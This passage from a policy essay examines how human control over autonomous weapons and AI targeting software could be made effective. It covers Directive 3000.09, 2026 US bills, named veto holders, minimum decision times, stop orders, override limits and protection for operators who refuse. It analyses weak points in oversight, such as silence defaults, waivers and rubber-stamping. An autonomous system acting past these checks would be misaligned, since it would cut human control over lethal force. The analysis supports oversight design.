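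Current policy treats a lack of human input as a stop only in limited cases. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or request more input. Within those limits, it may continue without further input. The directive's 2012 edition also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact, though they could still attack targets that an operator had already selected.

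The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill of July 2026, would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use. This is weaker than it looks because the "or" makes oversight alone sufficient. An operator who is only on the loop might count as oversight, and the action would then proceed if the operator said nothing.

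Coons and Reed propose a silence rule for Congress too. Under their bill as written, the defence secretary could exempt a weapon that lacks continuous human monitoring after judging it safer than the supervised alternatives and notifying the four congressional defence committees. Any one committee could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. If none objected, even for lack of time, the exemption would take effect.

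The default when no one responds should depend on the target. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and the ship could be lost if its defensive gun has to wait for permission. The House bill exempts missile defence for this reason, and the Coons-Reed bill exempts supervised weapons that intercept sudden attacks on equipment such as ships and vehicles. A strike on a building on a target list can nearly always wait, so it should not go ahead if no one responds.

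### A named holder

On the night before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior engineer at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to fly. A vice president at the company's Utah plant signed it instead and faxed it. McDonald's refusal had no effect because the procedure required a signature from Thiokol, not from him specifically.

A rule that names the holder prevents this kind of substitution, but that person may be asleep, ill or dead when the request arrives. The usual solution is to appoint a deputy, who should take over only when the holder is unreachable, and never because the holder has refused.

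The House bill comes closest to requiring a named holder for the stop. It would require the Pentagon to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force. Including termination matters because it makes stopping part of a specific person's job. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), would require named, accountable individuals for each system, including AI that recommends or ranks targets. That would cover the software stage that Directive 3000.09 seems to miss.

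"Ultimate human responsibility" could mean only that investigators know whom to blame. A person can carry all the blame for a strike without having had the right to refuse it or any practical means of stopping it. A useful rule would name one person who is responsible for the strike and has the authority and means to stop it.

### A source outside the file

The holder also needs to see evidence that did not pass through the approval chain. Independent sensor data did more than anything else to end the American missile alarms, while at Minab everyone seems to have worked from one record. The House bill would require, for five years, a second source that is not purely AI-generated. The faulty Minab record would probably have met that requirement, so the bill does not guarantee independent evidence. A better test would exclude any source the staff had used to build the target file, whether a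 person or a machine produced it.

Article 14 of the EU Act requires a two-person version of this check when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. The word "separately" is useful because nurses seldom double-check independently, even when they record two checks. But the rule doesn't require the two people to use separate evidence, so one blurred photograph could mislead both.

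The Senate committee wants systems to keep the data and logic behind each target selection. Investigators can use such a log after a strike, but an operator who sees it beforehand could discover that a target entry relies on a seven-year-old image. The Coons-Reed bill would also require monitoring for changes in "data inputs" that could make a system fail. If staff applied that monitoring to target records, it might catch a label that no longer matches how a building is used. This would be expensive because it requires new imagery and analysts to read it.

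### Enough time

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force against a target, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. The aim is to stop people from rubber-stamping the machine's proposals. A fixed minimum is easy to build into software and audit, and it would at least delay the machine's action.

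Five seconds is very little time. The West Point cadets had longer just to identify one aircraft, a much simpler task than judging whether a building is still a barracks. An operator could use five seconds to catch a slip, such as a cursor on the wrong vehicle, but not to question a database entry. A legal minimum could also become the normal allowance, with commanders feeling no need to give operators more than five seconds.

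When targets can wait, a command can make longer windows practical by adding reviewers. At five seconds each, one person could pass 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. At ten minutes each, the same list would take one person 167 hours, but 20 reviewers could finish it in a little over eight hours, about one shift. For a moving launcher or troops under fire, the command would need a shorter window and should expect more mistakes.

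Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Coons-Reed bill sets a minimum. ARI notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy calls for adopting AI at "wartime speed", which creates pressure against setting one. Waivers are another weakness in ARI's proposal, because commanders would be most likely to use them in the opening days of a war, which is when the Minab strike happened.

### A stop order that reaches everyone

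The pilot of each military aircraft must answer a "knock it off" call, so a missing answer shows who has not heard. A pilot whose radio has failed can rock the wings. For a local concern, an Air Force pilot can use a narrower call, "terminate", which ends one engagement without halting the whole exercise.

Suppose a stop order must reach ten units, and each has a 95% chance of receiving any one message. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten receive a single message is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If units must acknowledge the order, the sender can repeat it to those that don't reply. One repeat raises each unit's chance to 99.75% and the chance of reaching all ten to about 97.5%. If the enemy is jamming the only link, repeats don't help, and the units need an order that expires unless somebody renews it.

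After launch, a cancellation can come too late to stop a strike, as it did for the Pacific Command aircraft in 1980, but some weapons can still be stopped in flight. The US Navy can redirect newer Tomahawks by satellite, for example. This helps an objector only if they can reach the person who controls the satellite link before the missile arrives.

Under the Senate committee's text, operators would keep a means to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". That wording fits a drone that wanders out of its area better than a missile flying where its crew sent it, towards a mislabelled building. The separate duty to allow intervention "at all stages" is broader, though it is limited to what is practicable. The Coons-Reed bill does not require units to acknowledge a stop.

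An enemy who learned to imitate the signal on any recall channel could stop valid attacks. Opponents of adding a way to destroy nuclear missiles in flight have given this as one of their reasons. Authenticating the signal reduces the danger but adds time. For conventional weapons, being able to call back a strike seems worth the risk of losing some valid ones.

### Limits on override

Minuteman missile squadrons have an unusual arrangement in which each launch centre can vote for a launch or try to inhibit one, but several other centres together can override it. An objecting crew can therefore do more than complain, but it cannot veto a launch alone. The weakness is that the crews who outvote the objector know no more about the order than the objector does.

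Toyota's team leader can also cancel a worker's stop, but has to come and look at the fault first. This seems the better model, because the person who overrules the objection learns the reason for it. Requiring a written explanation is weaker. Doctors who prescribe by computer often have to dismiss safety alerts, and sometimes have to type a reason. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug alerts. Many of those alerts were unhelpful, and people may take a colleague's warning more seriously than one from software. Still, people who override something several times a day soon do it without much thought.

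American rules limit overrides mainly when a weapon is under development or about to enter service. Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and three before fielding, so each official has a veto. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. DefenseScoop reported that an earlier defence act requires unclassified reports to Congress on approvals and waivers until the end of 2029. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the act for fiscal 2026 also requires reporting of the reason for each waiver and its expected duration. Such safeguards are a small part of recent legislation. LawAI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act, many meant to speed adoption.

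The Coons-Reed bill would loosen the existing arrangement in one respect, by reducing the number of officials who can veto a weapon from three to one. It assigns the review to the under secretary for research and engineering, who must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding but does not need the vice chairman's approval. The under secretary could also waive an updated legal review during a real conflict. If the final act keeps this design, the review would still gain a firmer legal basis.

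All these limits concern approval of a weapon, so they do not help an operator who doubts a particular strike. Neither the directive nor the Coons-Reed bill requires a commander who overrules that operator to answer the objection or record it.

### Protecting the person who refuses

The nurses at Johns Hopkins could stop a doctor because the hospital's managers had promised to back them. Without that promise, a junior employee following the checklist would have had to confront a senior one alone several times a month. American regulations have given offshore oil workers similar backing since 2013, requiring companies to let everyone on a rig stop dangerous work "without fear of reprisal".

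An American soldier has no comparable protection. Military courts generally infer that an order is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys one takes the risk of being wrong. Whistleblower law protects reports to Congress or an inspector general. That can help after a bad strike, but it gives an operator no right to refuse one. The Senate committee's bill has a section on whistleblower protections, but the Coons-Reed provisions on AI weapons include none for an operator who calls a stop.

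Major Hering's career ended because he asked a question. Thiokol demoted McDonald when he told investigators about the argument before the launch, and reversed the demotion only after Representative Ed Markey proposed barring the company from NASA contracts. Few officers who stop a strike could count on a member of Congress hearing about it, least of all if the strike was secret.

If operators are protected from punishment for refusing, some may refuse out of fear, laziness or political disagreement. A narrow rule could protect only refusals that are honest, prompt and based on a stated factual claim, such as "this building has a playground". It should apply even when the claim turns out to be wrong. If the rule protected only correct refusals, an operator who was 80% sure would face a one-in-five chance of punishment for refusing, and many would sign instead.

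### The veto as a single point of failure

The main objection to relying on one person is that one person can be mistaken, threatened or slow. The objection is right, but it covers two kinds of failure that need different remedies. The holder can wrongly refuse and block a good action, or wrongly approve and remove the protection that the others were counting on.

The table uses the refusal rates from the three-officer example, again with independent errors. Under the hold, the action pauses while someone with new information reviews the refusal. That reviewer upholds 90% of justified refusals and 10% of mistaken ones. Under the recorded override, a superior reads the same file and upholds half of all refusals, whether justified or mistaken. These rates are invented, like the rest of the example.

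| Arrangement | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Good actions delayed, then carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder, refusal is final | 60% | 5% | 0% |
| Two holders, either refusal is final | 84% | 9.75% | 0% |
| One holder, refusal starts a hold | 54% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Two holders, either can start a hold | 75.6% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| One holder, recorded override by a superior | 30% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

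Adding a second veto holder stops the most bad actions but nearly doubles the false stops. Letting either of two people start a hold looks better for most conventional strikes. It stops more bad actions than a single final veto, with about a fifth as many false stops, but it delays roughly one good action in eleven. If each holder became a quarter less likely to refuse a bad action because the other was there, the pair would still stop about 63% of bad actions.

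Reviewing a refusal helps only if the reviewer has new information. If the reviewer just rereads the file and upholds half of the refusals, two veto holders stop 42% of bad actions, fewer than one officer with a final veto. A command that can't give the reviewer a new source of information would do better to leave the refusal final.

If a superior bullies one veto holder into approving an action, a second holder who reports to somebody else can still refuse. If an enemy bribes or threatens one holder into refusing, that holder can delay the action under the hold but cannot cancel it alone. Neither safeguard helps if one commander writes both holders' performance reports.

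The length of a hold should depend on how much harm waiting would do. The Minab strike could probably have waited a day. For troops under fire, a hold might last a minute, after which a commander could release the strike under their own name and with a stated reason. A president answering an incoming missile attack may have less than ten minutes, and a hold could use up most of them. With an order to use nuclear weapons first, there is usually more time to ask questions because no missiles are in the air yet.

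The default when a hold expires matters as much as the hold's length. If the strike goes ahead automatically, a commander can defeat the objection by keeping the reviewer busy. If the strike stays stopped, a reviewer who never answers has in effect upheld the refusal. Keeping the strike stopped is safer for fixed targets, and it gives the commander a reason to find the reviewer.

A recorded override on its own is the weakest of these remedies. NASA obtained a signed recommendation from Thiokol before the Challenger launch, but signing it did not make anyone reconsider the cold. Records are more useful alongside a hold, because a command can use them to count cases. The Senate committee wants a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that tests such systems by two-thirds. If the repository also included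 every refusal, the reason for it and what the target turned out to be, armed forces could measure how often a lone objector is right.
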